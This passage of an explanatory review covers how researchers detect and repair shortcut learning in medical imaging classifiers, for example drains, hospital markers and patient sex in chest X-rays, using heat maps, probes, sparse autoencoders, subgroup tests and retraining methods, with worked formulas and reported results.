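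The detector could do this because it had clean models to compare with. From 70 networks of each kind, it had learned to distinguish even faint differences that came with the shortcut from those that came with any new training run. The cause-for-concern measure has no such baseline, and the engineer with the knee model doesn't know what a clean model's maps would look like or how much they would vary between training runs. Cardozo and colleagues show how misleading the lack of a baseline can be by feeding the earlier measures "heat maps" of pure noise. These scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where a perfect explanation scores 1.000. The detector's accuracy on the same noise was 51%.

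The detectors' scores show that heat maps can contain evidence of a shortcut that people overlook, so better tools might help to find it. However, each detector was trained and tested on the same planted signal, so an engineer would have to know the shortcut already to build one. The scores don't show whether a detector trained on squares would recognise a model that relies on stripes, let alone one that relies on a hospital's scanner.

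### Shortcuts that people cannot see

DeGrave and colleagues thought a COVID-19 classifier might use a patient's sex as a shortcut. People may be unable to point to the cues for such a shortcut in an image, and they won't recognise it by looking at heat maps one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called OSCAR for this case. Like the detector, it depends on comparing models.

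The chest X-ray experiment used three models. The first was trained to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on 10,000 films, with 4,975 of women with an effusion and 4,975 of men without one. Only 25 films were of women without an effusion, and 25 were of men with one. The second model was trained for the same task on a balanced set, with 2,500 films from each of these four groups. The third was trained to predict sex from the balanced set.

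OSCAR makes a heat map of each test film for all three models, divides the film into blocks, and ranks the blocks by their average importance. The median rank of each block over all the test films gives one ranking per model. If the audited model relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's. But the two might also agree for innocent reasons, for example because every network pays more attention to the middle of the film than to the corners. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the balanced model explains, using a partial correlation:

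(r_AS − r_AB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_SB²))

Here r_AS is the correlation between the rankings of the audited model and the sex predictor, and r_AB and r_SB are their correlations with the balanced model. Suppose r_AS is 0.72. If r_AB is 0.9 and r_SB is 0.8, the partial correlation is zero, because the balanced model accounts for all the agreement between the audited model and the sex predictor. If r_AB is 0.5 and r_SB is 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.66, and the audited model shares something with the sex predictor that the balanced model lacks.

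For the chest X-rays, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the team divided the films. It was 0.89 for a model that detected Alzheimer's disease on brain scans after similarly skewed training. As the team added more women without effusions and men with effusions to the training set, the correlation fell towards zero and the model became more accurate for those patients. The measure therefore seems to vary with the strength of the shortcut.

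OSCAR is also supposed to show where in an image the shortcut is, but the evidence for that is mixed. Achara and colleagues tested this by reducing the influence of the image blocks that OSCAR linked to the shortcut and increasing the influence of those linked to the task. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces and the shortcut was gender, one network's accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, this worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell slightly for the other. This may be because the cues to sex in an X-ray are spread over most of the film, perhaps because of the shadow of breast tissue, which would leave no particular blocks to suppress.

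OSCAR can find shortcuts that people can't see in the images, but only if the auditor already suspects the attribute involved. The auditor needs a record of that attribute for every patient and enough balanced data to train two more models. The images must also be aligned so that each block covers roughly the same part of the body in every patient. Even then, the result is a correlation, and the balanced model used for comparison may have shortcuts of its own.

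### What the COVID-19 maps could show

DeGrave and colleagues were in a better position than the imaginary engineer. They knew that the positive and negative films came from different sources, and Zech and colleagues had already reported that networks could identify hospitals from metal markers. They therefore had reason to suspect the marker, which was visible, and they were examining films that contained it. Heat maps did best under these conditions in the planted-tag experiment. Adebayo and colleagues cite the COVID-19 study as one in which explanations identified a shortcut, and observe that researchers in such studies had often suspected or known about the shortcut beforehand.

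Even so, the highlighted markers would have been poor evidence without the marker swaps, because a normal model's maps can highlight a tag almost as strongly as a spurious model's maps do. The team also swapped markers that the maps had not highlighted, and the result suggests that the maps were not just highlighting bright objects. The team had no comparable experiment for the diaphragm, so its role remains a hypothesis.

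A map that highlights only the lungs is much less informative than one that highlights a marker. Most regions of an NIH film, including the lungs, are enough to identify the hospital, so a classifier could recognise the source from the texture or contrast of the lungs. That shortcut would resemble the blurred background, which the maps mostly failed to show. COVID-Net's developers found that the critical regions were mainly in the lungs, but their model could still have been using the source of the film.

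Swapping a small patch also could not test a cue that is spread across the whole film, such as contrast or texture. An auditor would first have to think of the cue and then alter the whole film, much as the skin-cancer team tinted whole photographs.

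## Can a model's internal features be audited directly?

Auditors have to suspect a marker before they can swap it, and heat maps often give them no reason to suspect it. Some researchers therefore study the network's internal activity, the list of numbers it computes for each image before producing its output. If they can break this list down into features that people can name, an auditor can search the names for "chest drain" or "text in the corner".

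### One model behind many diagnostic tools

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images. It converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers train a small classifier for each diagnosis on the embeddings. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. Its developers needed only 45 more X-rays to build a tuberculosis detector with an AUC of 0.95.

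A fault in the embeddings can affect every classifier that uses them. Glocker's team trained three classifiers on this model's embeddings, and all three were 10.7% to 11.6% worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients than their average across patient groups. A DenseNet-121 trained directly on the same films had smaller gaps. The team couldn't look for the cause inside the foundation model because its owner supplied only the embeddings.

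The embeddings of pathology models, which analyse microscope slides of tissue, can also reveal which hospital a slide came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study of ten such models, in which the hospital could be identified from the embeddings of nine with 93% to 99% accuracy. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that shortcuts harmed classifiers less when the embeddings mainly reflected biology rather than the hospital. According to *HERO* (2026), any model built on embeddings that contain information about the hospital or scanner inherits that information.

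### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains on a network's internal activity, leaving the network itself unchanged:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

Here x is the network's activity for one image, written as a list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe is a logistic regression that uses x to give the log odds that the image shows something specific, such as a chest drain. If the probe works on new images, the network's activity contains that information in a form that a diagnostic classifier could easily use.

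In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues applied probes to MedCLIP, a model trained to match chest X-rays with medical text. They attached 17 probes at successive depths of its image network and trained each to detect a disease, not a shortcut. The diseases were collapsed lung in NIH X-rays, and collapsed lung and enlarged heart in PadChest X-rays. They measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its prediction from 0.5. In earlier experiments with planted shortcuts, noise spread over the whole image had raised confidence in early layers, and a small object had raised it in later ones.

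On the NIH films, confidence stayed low until the 13th of 16 blocks and then rose. Among patients without a collapsed lung, it rose more for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues see this as consistent with the model using drains as a shortcut. But confidence also rose late for patients who had a collapsed lung and no drain, so the late blocks may simply be where the disease becomes detectable. Confidence was also measured as distance from 0.5, which doesn't show whether a drain moved the prediction towards disease or away from it.

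On the PadChest films, confidence in the collapsed-lung predictions jumped at the third block, which might reflect noise from different X-ray machines. But one make of machine had only four positive test cases, and its films also had an "R" in the corner. The team acknowledges that the curves don't show which kind of shortcut this was, if it was one. The drain labels were also unreliable. When the researchers inspected five NIH films that software had labeled "no drain", they found drains in three.

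Even a very accurate probe needs a baseline. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes to identify which of six sites had produced a brain scan, scored from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The probes scored 0.948 on a model pretrained on brain scans, 0.956 on the same network with random weights, and 0.95 on the scans alone, shrunk to a 12 × 12 × 12 grid. Pretraining had therefore not created the site signal, which was already easy to detect in the scans. Rahbar recommends also running every probe on an untrained network and on the raw images. A classifier could still use the site as a shortcut, even if the signal did not come from pretraining.

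### How a sparse autoencoder works

To build a probe for drains, an auditor has to think of drains and find labeled examples. Training a sparse autoencoder requires neither step. This small network rewrites the model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. Researchers can't interpret the numbers in the original activity one by one, because networks seem to represent more features than they have numbers, so each number contributes to several features.

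Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, use the standard design. The encoding step calculates the strength of each feature, and the decoding step tries to rebuild the original activity from those strengths:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder subtracts a learned baseline b_pre from the activity x. For each feature, it multiplies the result by that feature's weights and adds a constant. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which leaves the list of strengths z. In the decoder, every feature has a fixed pattern of activity. The decoder multiplies each pattern by the feature's strength, adds them all up and restores the baseline to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

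‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, which sets how heavily training penalises active features.

Suppose the activity has only two numbers, x = (3, 4), the baseline is zero, λ is 0.1 and there are three features.

| Feature | Encoding weights | Constant | Result | Strength | Decoding pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
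| Corner text | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Lung edge | (−1, 0.5) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Chest drain | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only the drain feature is active. The reconstruction is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), with a squared error of 0.01, so the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 × 4.9 = 0.50. The other two features could reconstruct the activity perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4, but the loss would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.70. Training therefore favors the description with one feature, even though its reconstruction is slightly imperfect.

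Training doesn't provide the names. Somebody has to look at the images that activate a feature and work out what they have in common.

### Naming features automatically

MedSAE rewrites MedCLIP's 512 numbers as 8,192 features, about 16 of which are active for a typical X-ray. Naming thousands of features by hand would be tedious, so Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma, a medical AI model that accepts images and text, to name them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues did the same for CT and MRI scans with a larger version of MedGemma. Both teams also used MedGemma to test the names.

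| | Renzulli and colleagues | Wesp and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford collection | 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans |
| Models examined | MedCLIP | BiomedParse (medical) and DINOv3 (general-purpose) |
| Basis for each name | 30 films that activate the feature | Five slices that strongly activate it, with details such as body part and type of scan |
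| Test of the name | Sort 60 films into those that match and those that don't | Pick the right name out of five |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 20% |
| Result | 21 different names scored at least 70% | Correct for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features |

Only two of MedCLIP's original numbers got names that scored as well as those of MedSAE's best 21 features. But MedSAE had 16 times as many features to name, and about 30% of them never activated. If the team tested all the rest, about eight names would have reached 70% accuracy by chance. The team also shuffled the names among the features, and accuracy fell. This is better evidence that the names carry information, although most are far from reliable.

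Feature names can also be too vague for an audit. One MedSAE feature's name describes a severe collapsed lung on the right with air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". An auditor needs to know whether the feature responds to the collapsed lung or to the tubes, but the name covers both.

Wesp and colleagues report better scores, but on an easier test. MedGemma chose among the names while viewing the same slices it had used to write the correct one, so the test doesn't show whether the name fits other images. The team tested only the 100 features per model whose top images had the most consistent anatomy, and the wrong options came from other features, which might represent a different part of the body. The study also excluded disease, so it shows that features can match anatomy and scan type but not whether they can separate a disease from its shortcuts. Wesp and colleagues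 call expert evaluation a key next step.

### When every collapsed lung had a drain

In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire tested whether named features could expose a real shortcut. For *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) chose 1,152 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and half showed neither, so a classifier could get every training label right by detecting drains.

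The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray foundation model, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups. For each feature, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received five X-rays with the active areas highlighted and scored how spurious the feature was from 0 to 10. The team used two prompts. In one, they told Claude that every collapsed lung in the data came with a drain. In the other, they didn't mention drains but asked about anything that isn't evidence of a collapsed lung, giving medical devices and image borders as examples.

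The language model selected 24 features with the prompt about drains and 38 with the general prompt, and 18 features were in both sets. With the general prompt, it also picked out heart-monitor leads, text at the top of the film and a strip of black padding. Using the general prompt is closer to the position of the engineer who doesn't know about the hospital tag, because the language model didn't have to be told which shortcut to look for.

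Fel and colleagues then used the selected features to train a classifier that relied less on drains. They compared films on which those features were strongly active with films on which they were weakly active, and calculated the direction v in which the two groups' embeddings differed. For a linear classifier with weights w, the simplest version of their method adds the penalty λ(w · v)² to the training loss. If w · v is zero, a change along v does not affect the score. The best versions used eight directions instead of one.

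They tested the classifiers on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain, and reported accuracy for whichever group did worst. Ordinary training on the drain-confounded films gave 33.3%, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Several versions of the penalty matched or beat the balanced result when they used the directions from the language model's selections. One patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, so a small lead over balanced training means little.

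As a whole, the selections agreed well with real drain labels. The team used those labels to calculate the drain direction separately, and the eight directions captured almost all of it, scoring 0.98 where 1 is complete. Eight random directions would score about 0.10. This is good evidence that the selected features included drains, but it doesn't show that each judgment was correct, and the team doesn't report that a radiologist reviewed them.

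The method also benefited somewhat from drain labels. The team used them to balance the 600 films for calculating the directions, so that half the patients in each diagnosis had drains, and to choose the method's settings. A hospital that didn't know about the shortcut couldn't do either. A drain is also easy to see in a highlighted film, while a scanner's texture would probably be much harder for a language model to recognise.

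### CXR-LanIC

*CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such features to make the diagnosis. Like a concept bottleneck model, its design predicts from a list of findings, but it discovers the findings instead of needing labels for each one.

Researchers first trained an ordinary classifier on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They then trained 100 transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict activity at a different point in the system instead of rebuilding their own input. From 1.5 million candidate features, they kept about 5,000, including 400 for devices and 500 for image artefacts. A logistic regression predicts each of five diagnoses from 20 to 50 of these features. A doctor could see how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and a developer could delete a feature for drains.

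The features do not have names yet, but Tang and colleagues planned to have a language model name them and radiologists check the explanations. The paper reports an average accuracy of 0.88 for the ordinary classifier but no comparable figure for the readable one. The transcoders' input includes text from the radiologist's report, so a feature that appears to detect fluid in an X-ray might partly reflect the word "effusion" in the report. That text would be missing for a new patient, whose X-ray has no report yet.

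### Whether the diagnosis depends on the feature

A correctly named feature may have no effect on the diagnosis. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this for 24 patient characteristics. They trained probes on embeddings from several foundation models. They also subtracted the part of the embedding that each characteristic could linearly predict, retrained classifiers for ten X-ray findings, and measured how much the AUC fell.

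| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Average fall in AUC after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to detect but made almost no difference. Heart failure, which was harder to detect, mattered most, perhaps because it causes some of the findings. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the data explained about half of the variation in these falls, so an auditor could start with the strongest associations. However, the subtraction doesn't remove everything, since a small neural network could still identify sex afterwards with an AUC of 0.97.

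An attention head controls how much information a network draws from each part of an image. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found one that focused on text in the corner of the film in 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays. When they digitally painted over the text, the head's attention to the lungs increased. But when they switched the head off in a diagnostic classifier, the prediction changed for 4.9% of the films where it had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

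Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information about the text. They may be right, but the result would be the same if the classifier detected the text and didn't use it. Filling in the text and measuring the change in diagnosis would be a better test of the shortcut, but when they filled in the text, they measured only attention.

A single sparse autoencoder feature can also have little effect on its own. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing any one of eight features never changed which aircraft the classifier identified. An auditor who switches off one drain feature and sees no change can't conclude that drains don't matter, because several other features may respond to them, as with the 24 drain features in Fel and colleagues' work.

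Changing many features at once can have measurable effects. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) switched off hundreds of features one at a time in models that write chest X-ray reports, and used automatic scoring to find which ones raised or lowered the number of errors. They then suppressed the harmful features and strengthened the helpful ones. In one model's reports, this removed 654 missed findings but added 1,112 false ones. Some features reduced one kind of error and increased another, so a label such as "harmful" depends on which error the auditor is measuring.

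### What the reconstruction leaves out

An auditor who examines only a sparse autoencoder's features can miss whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. MedSAE's reconstruction accounts for 98% of the variation in MedCLIP's activity, but training penalises errors by their size, not by their importance to a diagnosis. The missing 2% could include a faint signal of which hospital an image came from, and a classifier that gives that signal a large weight could still depend on it.

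Wesp and colleagues measured how much performance dropped on tasks such as identifying anatomy when sparse features replaced a model's original embeddings. The original embeddings had an average AUC of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. The best sparse versions kept 90% and 93% of those figures, but only about 78% and 84% of the performance above chance. Features that reconstructed a network's activity well were not always useful for these tasks. In a network with random weights, the sparse features explained up to 91.5% of the variation in activity, but their AUC was at most 0.651.

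Reconstruction errors can also spoil an experiment on a feature. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced a quarter or more of the model's activity with the reconstruction, the reports became much worse. They avoided this by adding only the difference that their edit made:

h′ = h + α(decode(z′) − decode(z))

Here h is the original activity, z and z′ are the feature strengths before and after the edit, and α sets the size of the change. If the edit changes nothing, the two decoded terms cancel and the activity stays the same. An auditor can use the same formula to switch off a drain feature and measure the change in log odds without also measuring the autoencoder's errors.

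## Does testing on new patients catch the same faults, and can they be repaired?

Ghassemi and London would rather test a model thoroughly than explain it. If thorough tests catch the same shortcuts, hospitals could do without heat maps, which work best on visible cues that somebody already suspects. DeGrave and colleagues object that a test at a new hospital misses any shortcut that also works there, such as using the patient's sex. But researchers can test a model on specific groups of patients, and such tests have exposed some serious faults without any explanation method.

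### Collapsed lungs without drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH films, which had an AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the patients it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labeled the collapsed lungs in the test set as drained or undrained, and the team calculated an AUC for each group. It was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. (The overall AUC should be about 0.91 if the team compared both groups with the same negative films, so it may have used different ones.)

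An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, but 80% of the patients with collapsed lungs in the test set already had chest drains. The overall AUC therefore mostly measured how well the model detected collapsed lungs in patients who were already being treated.

The result doesn't prove that the model detected drains. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without a drain, and a small collapse is harder to see, so even a model that didn't use drains might do worse on undrained patients. An auditor could test whether the model relies on drains by painting them out of some films. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model doesn't need to know the cause, since either way the model would miss too many of the patients who need treatment.

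Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. A label such as "collapsed lung" covers several kinds of patient, and good results for the common kinds can hide poor results for the others. Hidden stratification doesn't always involve a shortcut. A hip-fracture model from Adelaide had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98% of fractures overall, but only 90% of the subtle ones.

### Matching patients to cancel a shortcut

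Researchers can also choose the test patients so that a suspected cue no longer predicts the diagnosis. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), with a model trained on hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. Networks could also predict from the X-rays which scanner was used (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

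The team built test sets of about 200 films with fractures and 200 without. They chose the films without fractures from patients who otherwise resembled the fracture patients. If most of the fractures came from one scanner, most of the comparison films did too, so recognising the scanner did not help a model identify fractures.

| How the team chose the patients without fractures | AUC |
| --- | --- |
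| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched for body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched for hospital variables, such as the scanner | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). On ordinary test data, a classifier given only the hospital variables had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the image model's predictions came mainly from the patient and hospital variables. The model may have been poor at detecting fractures because it shrank each film to 299 × 299 pixels and used a network pretrained on everyday photographs.

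The team ran the same kind of test on the Adelaide model, with fewer variables to match. Its AUC was 0.99 whether the comparison patients were random or matched, so a model that really detects fractures can pass. But matching did not reveal that this model missed a tenth of the subtle fractures.

Badgeley and colleagues also estimated how much double counting hurts performance, a problem DeGrave worried about in models that infer a patient's age. They simulated a doctor who combines the image score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together and 0.79 for the patient's details alone. AUC measures only ranking, so the small drop from 0.86 to 0.84 doesn't rule out larger errors in the risk estimates. A doctor who counts age twice could rank patients almost correctly and still overestimate the risk for most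 of the elderly ones.

### Naming the subgroup

Badgeley and colleagues could match patients by scanner because the hospital had recorded which scanner was used. But the NIH data had no labels for drains until a radiologist noticed the pattern and added them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find subgroups. Experts can list them in advance, but will include only those they think of. They can instead look for patterns in the model's mistakes, but may overlook a rare group. Software can also group films that produce similar activity inside the model, then flag the clusters with the most errors. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the films in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters barely separated the subgroups the team already knew about.

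*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training encourages a network to ignore differences irrelevant to its task, so clustering its internal activity may not separate the films in which such a difference causes errors. Hospital records may not help either, because they leave out many properties of the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly warns that the details available to developers don't always match the groups in which a model fails. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* says that test sets must include the details needed to identify each subgroup, and that developers need subgroup results to obtain FDA approval.

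Subgroups also overlap, so a simple comparison can suggest the wrong cause. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a mammography model missed more abnormalities when the breast tissue had a distorted structure, even after the researchers adjusted for race, age and breast density. Race had no significant association with missed abnormalities.

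An explanation can suggest a subgroup that nobody has recorded. If a heat map highlights a drain, the auditor can label which patients have one. A subgroup test can then measure how much worse the model does for patients without a drain, which the heat map can't show.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) partly automates this by grouping similar heat maps, so that images the model classified using the same shortcut should end up together. Delzer and Bender found that it almost perfectly identified a shortcut as simple as a bright background, but produced no usable groups when the shortcut was a person's gender. They also tried it on microscope images of tissue that differed in colour between two hospitals. In one version of that dataset, SpRAy picked out images with a black bar across them instead of those with the unusual colour. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it may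 have been a second, unplanned shortcut.

### Race in X-rays

People can't see some cues. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images, a task that radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks' AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.99 in external tests on X-rays.

The team could not find the cue the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave 0.65. The networks usually performed almost as well with only one ninth of a film, and they still did well on films filtered until no anatomy was recognisable. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above, so some of the signal lay outside those regions.

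*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports weaker results for ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of race did not transfer well between institutions, and the models seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The strength of the signal may therefore depend on the type of image.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a network can recognise race without relying on it much for diagnosis. A good average AUC can still hide unequal errors. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in groups such as Black women, and that its gaps between groups were larger than radiologists' gaps. Testers can find such gaps without knowing which image features the network uses, but only if they know each patient's race.

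### A correction that works in only one place

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used six public chest X-ray collections, only two of which recorded race. They trained 3,456 models on one of those two, a collection from Boston, and compared how often each model missed disease in different groups. For an enlarged heart, ordinary models' miss rates differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Models whose internal activity revealed more about patients' age, sex or race tended to have larger gaps between groups.

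Several training methods closed the gaps with little loss of AUC. One of them, Group DRO, gives extra weight to the groups on which the model does worst. Another trains the model so that a second network has difficulty identifying the patient's group. In models that predict whether a film is normal, though, more equal error rates came with larger differences in calibration between groups.

The team then tested the models on the other collections. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. A hospital therefore can't assume that a developer's correction will work for its own patients.

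The models that were fairest elsewhere were often those whose internal activity revealed the least about patients' demographics. To choose a model on that basis, a developer has to probe its internal activity, because testing its outputs doesn't measure this.

### Cropping to the lungs

Once auditors have found a shortcut, the simplest repair is to remove it from the image. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) trained a network to outline the lungs, then removed everything else from each X-ray. The table gives F1 scores.

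| Task | Whole film | Lungs only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect COVID-19 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Identify the collection a film came from | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The models trained on whole films probably used writing in the corners, which their heat maps highlighted. Cropping may also have removed some useful information, since the outlines sometimes left out the area where the lung overlaps the heart.

After cropping, the lungs alone still contained a lot of information about a film's source. The F1 score for identifying films from the collection that supplied most of the healthy ones was 0.91. The heat maps mainly highlighted the lungs, so anyone judging by them would have thought the repair had worked.

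### Rebalancing and separating features

Other repairs change the training rather than the image. Müller and Berens compared several of these in a benchmark published in February 2026. In one experiment, they trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which 95% of the films showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. Per 1,000 films, this is roughly 475 men with fluid, 475 women without it, 25 women with it and 25 men without it. A network that recognises sex can learn that the log odds of fluid are ln(475/25) = 2.9 for men and −2.9 for women.

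Rebalancing means training the network on the rare films more often. If each rare film appears 19 times as often as a common one, all four groups have equal weight and both log odds fall to zero. Recognising sex then no longer helps to predict fluid. However, the network still trains on only 25 different films of women with fluid, and may memorise them.

Feature separation splits the network's description of a film into two lists of numbers, z₁ and z₂. One classifier predicts fluid from z₁, and another predicts sex from z₂. Training minimises

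L + λD(z₁, z₂)

Here L is the average error of the two classifiers, D measures how strongly the two lists depend on each other, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The aim is to keep information about sex out of z₁, because the diagnosis uses only that list.

One choice for D is distance correlation, which is high when patients who are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂:

D(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √(dCov(z₁, z₁) × dCov(z₂, z₂))

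dCov(z₁, z₂) = √(Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / N²)

Aᵢⱼ is the distance between patients i and j in z₁, adjusted so that each row and column in the table of distances averages zero. Bᵢⱼ is the same for z₂, and N is the number of patients.

Suppose there are four patients, a man and a woman with fluid and a man and a woman without it, and z₂ is 1 for men and 0 for women. If z₁ has the same values, the adjusted distances in both lists are −0.5 for two patients of the same sex and +0.5 for two of different sexes. All 16 products are 0.25, so dCov is √(4/16) = 0.5 and D is 1. If z₁ is instead 1 for patients with fluid and 0 for the others, half of the products are +0.25 and half are −0.25, so they cancel out and D is 0. The penalty is therefore lower when z₁ describes fluid than when it describes sex.

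Müller and Berens tested the classifiers on a balanced set, in which sex did not predict fluid, and on an inverted set, in which 95% of the films came from the groups that were rare in training. A model that used only sex would have an AUC of 0.50 on the balanced set and 0.05 on the inverted one. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could identify sex from z₁ (chance is 50%).

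| Training | AUC, balanced | AUC, inverted | Sex identified from z₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

The distance correlation penalty did little for the AUC on its own, probably because fluid and sex nearly always went together in the training data. Even a perfect fluid detector's output would depend strongly on sex in those data, so the penalty discourages correct predictions. Rebalancing removes that conflict and accounts for nearly all of the improvement in AUC, but adding the penalty left much less information about sex in z₁. On eye scans with an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut, adding the penalty to rebalancing raised the inverted AUC from 0.90 to 0.98.

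These methods need training images labeled for the shortcut. Müller and Berens addressed only one known shortcut at a time, and they warn that a model may switch to another when it can no longer use the first.

### Repairs with eight examples

Rebalancing is harder when very few patients break the pattern. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender reported tests of five repairs, mostly using 800 training images with only eight in each rare group. Before repair, one tissue classifier was 99% accurate on validation images that had the same shortcut as its training images, but 55% accurate on a balanced test.

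They used Group DRO and DFR, which retrains only the network's last layer on a small balanced set. They also tested three repairs based on explanations. RR-ClArC, like Fel and colleagues' method for drains, penalises the network for responding to the direction in its internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction from the activity.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds altered images to a classifier's training data. Suppose the classifier changes its answer from "healthy" to "cancer" when a pink tissue image is turned purple. An expert sees that the tissue is still healthy, so the developers add the purple image to the training data with the label "healthy". This supplies the purple images of healthy tissue that the training data lacked, without anyone having to label images by color, the shortcut in this example.

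The table gives each classifier's accuracy on its worst-performing group, for tissue images and for ovarian follicles. For the follicles, the shortcut was size.

| Repair | Tissue, shortcut in both classes | Tissue, weaker shortcut | Follicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.2% | 42.1% | 48.1% |
| DFR | 23.0% | 60.5% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO | 53.9% | 75.6% | 66.7% |
| P-ClArC | 62.6% | 65.3% | 66.7% |
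| RR-ClArC | 68.7% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| CFKD | 45.9% | 36.2% | 66.7% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based repairs generally worked better, and that CFKD was the most consistent. It had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine tests, but five of those six used coloured squares or photographs of faces. No method was consistently best on the medical images, and CFKD made the worst group worse in one test. A network trained on balanced data also stood in for the human expert, which a hospital with skewed data would not have. (Bender helped to develop CFKD.)

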